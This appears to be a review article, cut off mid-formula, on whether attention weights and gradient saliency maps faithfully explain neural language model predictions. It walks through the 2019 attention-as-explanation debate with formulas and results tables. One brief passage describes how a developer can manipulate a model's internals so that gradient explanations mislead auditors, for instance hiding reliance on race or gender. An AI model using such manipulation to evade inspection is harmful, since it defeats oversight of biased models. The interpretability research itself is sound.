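# Can attention weights and gradients mislead? The reliability and manipulation of explanations of neural language models

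## What attention weights and gradients are, and what they are asked to explain

Attention weights and gradient saliency maps are two ways to score how much a neural language model relied on each word of a text to produce an output. The model computes attention weights as it produces the output. An analyst computes gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Both methods give each token (a word or part of one) a score, and software can display the scores as a heatmap, with darker shading behind higher-scoring words. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions, and a model's developer can manipulate gradients.

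*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows an attention heatmap over a review that calls a film a waste of time. A sentiment classifier scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the heatmap highlights the word "waste". The heatmap establishes only that one layer of the model gave a large weight to that word's position. Most people looking at it will conclude that the model called the review negative because of "waste", but this conclusion also assumes that the words with large weights are responsible for the output. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested that assumption.

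Researchers have read attention weights this way from the beginning. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention for translating English into French, plotted the weights, and read them as showing which English words were important for each French one. In one plot, the weights for "zone économique européenne" run in reverse order across "European Economic Area", as a bilingual reader would expect. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models. Jain and Wallace quote that line as the common view but omit its second half, which limits the claim to tasks like translation and summarization, where the model aligns outputs with inputs. A sentiment classifier has no such alignment to show because it outputs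 only one number.

### The model behind the 2019 dispute

The classifier in the film review example is small by today's standards, so we can write it out in full. It first looks up each of the $T$ tokens in an embedding table, which gives a vector $x_t$ for the token at position $t$.

Next comes the encoder, the part that turns these vectors into representations of words in context. Jain and Wallace mostly used a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the tokens in order and updates a running state at each one, with learned gates that control what it keeps. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from the left and another from the right, then joins their states at each position:

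$$h_t = [\overrightarrow{h}_t ; \overleftarrow{h}_t]$$

The state $h_t$ at "waste" therefore holds information about the words before it and the words after it, as well as about "waste".

The attention layer gives each state a raw score and turns the scores into weights:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(e_k)}$$

This is additive attention, introduced by Bahdanau and colleagues. The model learns $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ during training. The vector $q$ is a query, such as the representation of a question that the model has to answer from the text. When there is no question, as with a lone film review, $q$ is either another trained parameter or absent (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). The exponential formula on the right, called a softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum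 to 1. Reviews in the IMDB collection that Jain and Wallace used average 179 tokens, so an even spread would give each token a weight of about 0.006.

The model then takes the weighted sum of the states, and an output layer turns that sum into a prediction:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ is a trained vector and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies $h_t$, the encoder's state at word $t$, which depends on the surrounding words. It does not multiply $x_t$, the word's own embedding, but the heatmap shows $\alpha_t$ over word $t$. For comparison, Jain and Wallace ran a simpler encoder in which each $h_t$ depends only on token $t$, so labelling the token with $\alpha_t$ is accurate there.

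### Attention in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and built the whole model around attention. In their design, the transformer, learned matrices turn the representation at each position into a query, a key and a value vector. The query at one position meets the keys at all the positions it may attend to, and the closeness of each match sets a weight. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. With the vectors for all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with keys of dimension $d_k$,

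$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each such unit is called a head. A layer runs several heads side by side, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The first transformer had six encoder layers with eight heads each. A residual connection around every attention step adds each position's existing representation to the heads' combined output.

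Attention weights are harder to turn into a heatmap in a transformer than in the LSTM classifier. The LSTM classifier has one weight per token, so a sentence of 20 tokens has 20 weights. The encoder of the first transformer has 48 heads, each with a weight for every pair of positions, so the same sentence has 19,200 weights. To draw a heatmap, someone has to choose a head or average over many. The residual connections also let information reach higher layers without passing through any attention weight, and from the second layer on, every position already holds a mixture of tokens. Vaswani and colleagues still hoped that attention would make models more interpretable as a side benefit, and they found heads whose weights seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence.

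### Gradients, and scores made from them

Gradient methods need no attention layer. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score that the model gives to class $c$ when its input is the sequence of embeddings $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$. The gradient for token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f_c(x)$$

It is a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding, and analysts usually reduce it to its length. A long gradient means that a slight change to that embedding would move the score a lot. Taking the dot product of the gradient with the embedding gives a different score, called gradient times input:

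$$\nabla_{x_t} f_c(x) \cdot x_t$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with an investment example. Suppose two investments grow into a total capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first investment, and only 10,000 from the second. Bastings and Filippova use *sensitivity* for how much the output responds to a change in an input, which the gradient measures, and *saliency* for how much each input contributed to the output, which gradient times input measures. Someone asking why a model reached its output usually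 wants to know the contributions. The field uses these terms loosely, though. People call maps of either quantity saliency maps, and "saliency method" covers any method that scores each input token's importance.

A gradient describes the model at one exact input, and it can be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it. The classifier was right all the way along, but the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

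$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x} f_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. For text, the noise goes into the embeddings.

A gradient can also vanish where it should not. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 instead of 1 had $x$ been 0. Integrated gradients, the method they propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the real one:

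$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - b_t) \cdot \int_{0}^{1} \nabla_{x_t} f_c\big(b + u\,(x - b)\big)\, du$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. For text, the baseline is often a row of zero vectors, and a different baseline can give different scores. The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to meet certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and it proves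 uniqueness under four other sets of axioms.

Leave-one-out deletes a token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, so it needs no derivatives. Li and colleagues used this kind of erasure on sentiment models. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over all the test examples that contained the word. "Waste" scored 4.6 in their bidirectional LSTM and 2.3 in a plain recurrent network. The method needs one run of the model per token, plus one for the intact text.

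In their 2019 comparisons, Jain and Wallace took the derivative with respect to the entry that marks which vocabulary word is at position $t$. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the gradient dotted with the word's embedding, so their "gradient" score is the absolute value of gradient times input. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it.

### Three tokens worked through

Take a made-up review of three tokens, "awful dull film". Let the attention weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, let each state be a single number (−4, −2 and 0), and let the score be their weighted sum, with negative scores meaning a negative review:

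$$0.5 \times (-4) + 0.3 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 0 = -2.6$$

| Token | Attention weight | State | Weight × state | Share of the score | Score without the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 | 77% | −1.20 |
| dull | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 23% | −2.86 |
| film | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | −3.25 |

"Film" receives a fifth of the attention but contributes nothing to the sum, while "awful" receives half the attention and contributes 77% of the sum. If the weights are held fixed, the derivative of the score with respect to each state is that state's attention weight. So in this toy model, attention weights measure sensitivity, and the products in the fourth column measure saliency.

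The last column assumes that deleting a token doesn't change the other tokens' states and that the softmax redistributes the freed weight in proportion to their existing weights. Without "film", the weights on the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the score drops to −3.25. Although "film" has a zero share, it kept the score higher by taking weight that would otherwise have gone to more negative words. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "film" above "dull", while attention weight and share both rank "dull" higher. All the columns are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and heatmaps rarely come with a label for which measure they show.

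Researchers compare such scores, and the outputs that go with them, using three standard measures:

- Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two output distributions, so that predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, here usually two sets of attention weights, by averaging the divergence of each from their midpoint; it runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.693 for distributions with no overlap.
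- Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the fraction of pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the fraction they put in opposite orders, which gives 1 for full agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

In the toy review, attention and leave-one-out rank two of the three pairs of tokens in the same order, so their tau is 1/3. Attention and share of the score have a tau of 1, even though "film" gets 20% in one and 0% in the other, because tau depends only on the order of the tokens.

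### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) separates global explanations, which concern a model's behaviour as a whole, from local ones, which concern a single decision. The heatmap over the film review is local. People want local explanations so that they can find shortcuts a model has learned from flawed data, debug models, and help users in medicine or law decide when to trust a prediction (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*). These uses all require explanations that are true of the model, and an explanation that looks right may not be.

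Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its usual terms for judging explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

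An explanation can also help its users without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the heatmaps that highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, yet none of the heatmaps would have anything to do with how the model worked. In the film review, "waste" is the word a human reader would pick, so the heatmap would look convincing whether or not the model had used that word.

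### Three ways an explanation can mislead

An explanation can mislead even when the model is ordinary and nobody is trying to deceive. Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder was a cause. The attention layer weighs states that other words have already influenced, but the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word. A large weight at "waste" may partly reflect what the LSTM gathered from the rest of the sentence. The vanishing gradient in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues is another failure of this kind.

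An explanation can mislead because somebody altered the model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, describe an organisation that builds a model and wants outside inspectors, perhaps auditors, to find nothing wrong with it. The organisation has full access to the model and can change its internals while leaving its predictions nearly the same. A lender or a court, for example, may not want it known that its model relies on race or gender.

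An adversary who cannot change the model may instead alter the input text, looking for a wording that changes the heatmap but keeps the prediction. The closest evidence among the early work on gradients comes from images. Smilkov and colleagues found unstable gradients without any adversary. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests whether heatmaps stay the same when the input is encoded differently, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for another. Plain gradients passed, giving identical heatmaps for both networks. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests do not carry over easily to language, because text is discrete. An image can change by an amount too small to see, but the smallest edit to a sentence usually swaps one token for another. If the heatmap then changes, the model may really have used different words.

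## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

In 2019 two pairs of researchers independently tested whether attention weights identify what a text classifier relied on, and both found that they often do not. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, such as gradients and leave-one-out scores, and different weights should lead to different predictions. If a model gives the same prediction under a very different set of weights, they argued, the second set is as plausible an explanation as the first.

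They illustrated this with the film review that the classifier scored 0.01. Without changing the rest of the model, they found another set of attention weights that emphasises "was" instead of "waste", and the score stayed at 0.01. A reader would therefore blame a different word for the negative prediction depending on which heatmap they saw. Even randomly shuffling the weights over the words of this review changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

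*Attention is not Explanation* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Jain and Wallace object to presenting a heatmap of attention weights as the reason for a particular prediction, and they limit the objection to models with recurrent encoders, such as the LSTM classifier. They accept that attention makes models more accurate.

### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven text datasets, question-answering models on four more, and one model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For every test text, they computed a gradient score and a leave-one-out score for each token. They held the attention weights at the values shown in the heatmap when computing the gradient score, and they measured the leave-one-out score as a total variation distance. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights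 and each set of scores.

The table gives the average tau for each class or, for bAbI, for each of its three tasks. The averaging encoder is the simple one in which each state depends on a single token.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
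| SST | Sentiment of single sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| ADR Tweets | Whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | Whether a hospital summary has the code for diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
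| Anemia | Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN | Which name is missing from a statement about a news story | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI | Answers to questions about very simple stories | 0.23, 0.17, 0.30 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.76 | 0.23, 0.11, 0.31 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, if we ignore ties. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. On 20 Newsgroups, agreement for the BiLSTM is only 54 to 57%, although that classifier was very accurate (an F1 score of 0.94). With the averaging encoder, agreement is about 83% on both IMDB and 20 Newsgroups. The BiLSTM's correlations are weak, though on IMDB they are statistically significant for nearly every review.

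The algebra supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the encoder is to blame. For a classifier with one output, the gradient score of token $t$ with the weights held fixed is

$$g_t = \sigma' \left| \sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s \, \theta^\top \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\, x_t \right|$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the output function at this input. In the averaging encoder, changing token $t$ changes only the state $h_t$, so every term but one disappears:

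$$g_t = \sigma' \, \alpha_t \left| \theta^\top \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\, x_t \right|$$

With the averaging encoder, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, which guarantees some agreement between them. The high correlations for this encoder are therefore weak evidence that its attention is faithful. In a BiLSTM, changing one word can change the state at every position, so a word with a tiny weight can still get a high gradient score through the weights on other positions. The comparison does show how much agreement is lost when the encoder mixes information across words. Leave-one-out, which doesn't hold the weights fixed, gives a similar result. Its correlation with attention was on average about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM.

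The choice of Kendall's tau is easier to criticise. Most words in a long text hardly matter to the prediction, so their ranking by importance is close to arbitrary, but tau counts every pair. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this and gave two reasons to think that noise didn't fully explain the weak agreement they found. First, noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed better with each other than attention did with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Second, noise should have affected the averaging encoder too.

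Jain and Wallace conceded that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few top words. Their Diabetes results show why tau could miss such agreement. The hospital summaries average 1,858 tokens, or about 1.7 million pairs, and any single word appears in only 0.1% of those pairs. Jain and Wallace believed that a few telltale words determined the positive cases, and their other tests supported this. Yet tau was lower for the positive cases (0.38) than for the negative ones (0.47). A low tau is good evidence that attention misranks the words of a text as a whole, but much weaker evidence that it picks the wrong top word. Jain and Wallace also warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as the ground truth.

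### Different weights with the same prediction

In the second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly. They ran the encoder once, kept its states, and randomly shuffled the attention weights among positions. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts where one word had a large weight, the output barely changed, even though shuffling almost always moves that weight to another word.

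The positive Diabetes cases were an exception, which shows that the test can detect weights that matter. Shuffling the attention weights in these cases changed the predictions a lot, presumably because the model needed to attend to a few telltale words to predict diabetes.

A random shuffle may also miss the most damaging alternatives, so Jain and Wallace searched for them. For each text they looked for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ as far as possible from the model's own weights $\hat\alpha$, and from each other, that left the output almost unchanged:

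$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(x, \alpha^{(i)}), \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)\big] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

They set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and then kept the most distant set of weights that stayed within the tolerance.

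For the toy review "awful dull film", such a search could replace the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave a score of −2.6, with 0.65, 0 and 0.35. The score stays exactly the same, although "dull" now gets no attention and "film" gets more than before.

For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum, so the two heatmaps hardly overlapped. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the largest original weight was high. The positive Diabetes cases were again an exception, as the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals.

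These results count against the common reading of a heatmap, that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to these words and not to others. If a prediction stays the same when the weights change, the original weights weren't necessary for it, but the model still used them. A text may also contain several good reasons for one prediction, and a heatmap that shows only one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace raised this possibility and answered that a model should then highlight all the reasons. They also admitted that their trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on the point that such weights are not the model's own.

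### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, which checks only whether attention weights rank the states entering the attention layer by importance. Attention can't fail this test merely because the encoder mixes information from different words, since the test never traces a state back to a word.

They trained six architectures on each of four datasets, for a total of 24 models. Three datasets contained reviews to classify by rating (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp), and the fourth contained questions to classify into ten topics (Yahoo Answers). Half of the architectures were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and a final one over the sentences. The other half had a single attention layer over all the words. Each kind had three versions, one with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional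 encoder that mixes in only the two nearest words or sentences on either side, and one with no encoder.

To erase a state, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they summed to 1 again. Without the scaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. The last column of the toy review's table uses the same method. All three of its scores are negative, so erasing any one word does not change the decision.

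Serrano and Smith first erased the state with the largest weight and compared the effect with that of erasing a random other state. For the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, where the states stand for sentences, Serrano and Smith report these percentages of test texts:

| Dataset | Only the top state flips the decision | Only the random state does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
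| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Some of the table's results favor attention. When exactly one of the two erasures flipped the decision, it was the erasure of the top state in 74 to 90% of cases. Erasing the top state also shifted the output probabilities more in the vast majority of texts, and most of the exceptions were near ties. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these models usually choose among ten or fewer sentences. They think redundancy is the likely explanation. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. The top weight may well point to a sentence that supports the decision, even though erasing that sentence does not change the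 decision.

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased states one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip the decision after few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with two rankings that use gradients. For these two, they took the derivative of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, rather than with respect to the words, and ranked states either by that derivative or by the derivative times the weight.

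Attention often did better than the random order but much worse than the gradient rankings. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the plain gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer erasures than attention did for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Smaller sets of states could therefore change the decision, but attention did not rank them at the top. Nobody knows how far the gradient rankings were from the best possible order, since finding the smallest set would mean trying every subset.

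For single states, however, the gradient ranking was no better than the attention ranking. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the state ranked highest by gradient flipped the decision less often than erasing the one ranked highest by attention. Ranking states by the product of gradient and attention weight worked better than ranking by attention alone in all 24. The weights therefore contain useful but incomplete information about importance.

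Several models typically changed their decision only after nearly all the states were removed. An explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use, even if it ranks them correctly.

The encoder made a large difference here too. In the models with a single attention layer, decisions flipped much sooner with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many states. With no encoder, attention ranked the states at least about as well as gradients did. The models without an encoder were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones, so a developer who wants more informative attention weights may have to give up some accuracy.

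Serrano and Smith stated their conclusion more cautiously than Jain and Wallace did, writing that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". The single-state results fit that wording better than a flat denial that attention indicates importance.

### Which models the experiments cover

Bibal and colleagues list later work that supports the sceptics. For instance, Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling test in 2020 on LSTM models for several tasks and again found little change in the outputs. They also found that much of the attention went to punctuation on several datasets. But all the supporting experiments that Bibal and colleagues list used LSTMs or hierarchical attention networks, so they strengthen the finding only for those kinds of model.

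Jain and Wallace replaced the weights of the model's only attention layer. In a transformer, changing the weights in an early layer also changes the queries and keys from which later layers compute their weights. The 2019 experiments did not measure how much such a change would matter. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of each model, and they warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, both of which transformers use, might behave differently. One part of the diagnosis probably applies to transformers, because they also mix information from different words, but the effect could be larger or smaller than in a BiLSTM.

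The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. Jain and Wallace left out translation, arguing that people more often want explanations of classifiers. Serrano and Smith pointed out that counting flipped decisions wouldn't work for translation or language modelling, because the model chooses among so many words that almost any change might flip the choice. Large language models produce text this way, so the 84 to 90% figure has no direct counterpart for them.

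### The causal objection

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued that attention can't provide causal explanations, whatever the experiments find. They relied on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, on which a causal explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Answering them requires changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect changes. The change must also be *surgical*, which Grimsley and colleagues take to mean that the other variables stay fixed.

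Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, change attention weights and watch the output, so Grimsley and colleagues take them to be making causal claims. Grimsley and colleagues object that attention is one part of a larger system, and that the weights depend on everything the earlier layers computed. They argue that nobody can change the weights while holding all the other relevant variables fixed, so the interventions aren't surgical and can't establish a causal link in either direction. They conclude that "by definition, attention is not explanation".

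The weak step is the requirement to hold everything else fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry describes a surgical change in $A$ as one that can affect $B$ only by a route that goes through $A$. In its example of a change that fails this test, giving patients a drug helps them recover through a placebo effect, which bypasses the drug itself. Variables between $A$ and $B$ are free to change, and they must change if $A$ works through them. For example, flipping a switch causes a lamp to light, even though nobody can flip the switch and hold the current fixed.

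Jain and Wallace's intervention meets this standard. They computed the encoder's states once and held them fixed, so the new weights could affect the output only through the weighted sum. A narrower version of the objection holds, because attention weights must sum to 1 and raising one means lowering others. When Serrano and Smith erase one weight and rescale the rest, they change every weight in the layer, so the result isn't purely the effect of the erased weight.

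The argument also covers far more than attention, as Grimsley and colleagues acknowledge. They hold that the depth of modern networks prevents anyone from explaining them causally by manipulating their parts. If that were right, no internal part of a deep network could support a causal explanation, and attention would be no worse in this respect than any other part. They recommend non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

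But researchers now routinely intervene on the internal parts of networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies the same interventionist account to neural networks and treats changing their parts piece by piece as the way to learn what each one contributes. In a small example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a network that computes a true-or-false function outputs −1.2, meaning false, for a certain input. Changing one of its hidden units from −0.34 to 1.34, with the input unchanged, raises the output to 0.48, meaning true. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats several common techniques as interventions of this kind, including ablation, which removes a component, and activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention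 Head Intervention* (2026) presents the 2019 results as a reason to intervene on attention heads instead of only looking at the attention patterns they produce.

Grimsley and colleagues make a more modest claim that is better supported, that attention weights *alone* can't serve as causal explanations. A heatmap shows the weights from a single run, but not what the model would have done with other weights. An experimenter can find that out by changing the weights, but the result concerns the state at a position. If the model's encoder mixes words, the experimenter must also change the input to learn whether the word at that position was responsible.

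## The case that attention can explain under tested conditions

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the experiments with swapped weights couldn't settle whether attention weights explain predictions, and they proposed four tests that a developer can run on a particular model and dataset. They did not claim that attention weights always explain predictions, and they accepted the other half of the evidence against attention, that its weights correlate weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

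### Two objections to swapping weights

An attention layer computes its weights from the encoder's states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation by inserting new weights by hand, and they searched for a fresh set for every text. They therefore never showed that one trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is that weights no model produced aren't equally good explanations of what a model did. Bibal and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues went further in 2021 and called the swaps meaningless, because a model with swapped weights is no longer a trained model. That is too strong, since a swap does show how the output layer responds to other weights, though not whether a trained model would ever produce them.

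The second objection is that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unsurprising that the search had found alternatives. In a classifier with one output, let $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ be the score that the state at position $t$ would give on its own. Any non-negative weights that satisfy two equations leave the model's score $s$ unchanged:

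$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t = 1, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t = s$$

An average IMDB review has 179 attention weights, which leaves 177 degrees of freedom. The toy review "awful dull film" had only one, and that was enough to reduce the attention on "dull" to zero.

The strength of the second objection depends on what counts as an explanation. Some researchers mean a plausible account of a decision, and under that definition a second plausible account does not count against the first. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that, by this stricter standard, very different weights behind the same prediction would be a real problem, and they designed one of their tests to search properly for such weights.

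Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their argument as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the online discussion that followed. In the revised version, they admitted that the swapped weights might be unlikely but kept their conclusion. The four researchers later wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites the second objection to support using attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as explanations. But the objection only removes one argument against attention. It is not evidence that a given model's weights are informative. In a summary for AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter advised researchers to reach a separate conclusion for each task and setting.

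### Does the model need its attention weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the same kind of BiLSTM classifier as Jain and Wallace, using six of the same datasets. For the first test, they trained a second model whose attention weights were always uniform. They argued that if this model does as well as the ordinary one, there is little point in reading the ordinary model's weights.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) ran a companion test on a slightly larger BiLSTM. They trained it with ordinary attention and made the weights uniform only afterwards. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy on the positive class from 0 to 1.

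| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 when trained with uniform weights | Loss from retraining | Loss from switching to uniform weights after training (Tutek and Šnajder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
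| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case but dropped the two news datasets as unsuitable for the debate. One of these, 20 Newsgroups, had produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's comparison.

The last column makes that decision less clear-cut. Retraining with uniform weights tests whether a model could manage without learned attention, while switching to uniform weights after training tests whether the trained model relies on it. On 20 Newsgroups, a model trained with uniform weights loses almost nothing, but a model trained with learned attention loses about a tenth of its score when switched to uniform weights. A developer who wants to explain a deployed model needs the second result as well as the first.

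### How much do the weights vary anyway?

Jain and Wallace reported large divergences between a model's attention weights and the alternatives they found, but gave no baseline for ordinary variation. Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied one by training eight more models that differed from the original only in their random starting values. The new models' attention weights stayed surprisingly close to the original's on SST. On negative Diabetes cases, they differed a lot even without a search for alternatives, so the large divergences Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable.

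This baseline helps to interpret the search, but it does little to support the use of heatmaps. If the same classifier, retrained on the same data, highlights different words in a patient's record, the original heatmap may still describe one model accurately, but a doctor shouldn't take it as a finding about the record.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

The most demanding of the four tests answers the first objection directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire new model, the adversary $a$, to copy the predictions of an ordinary base model $b$ while attending to different positions. For each training text, the loss is

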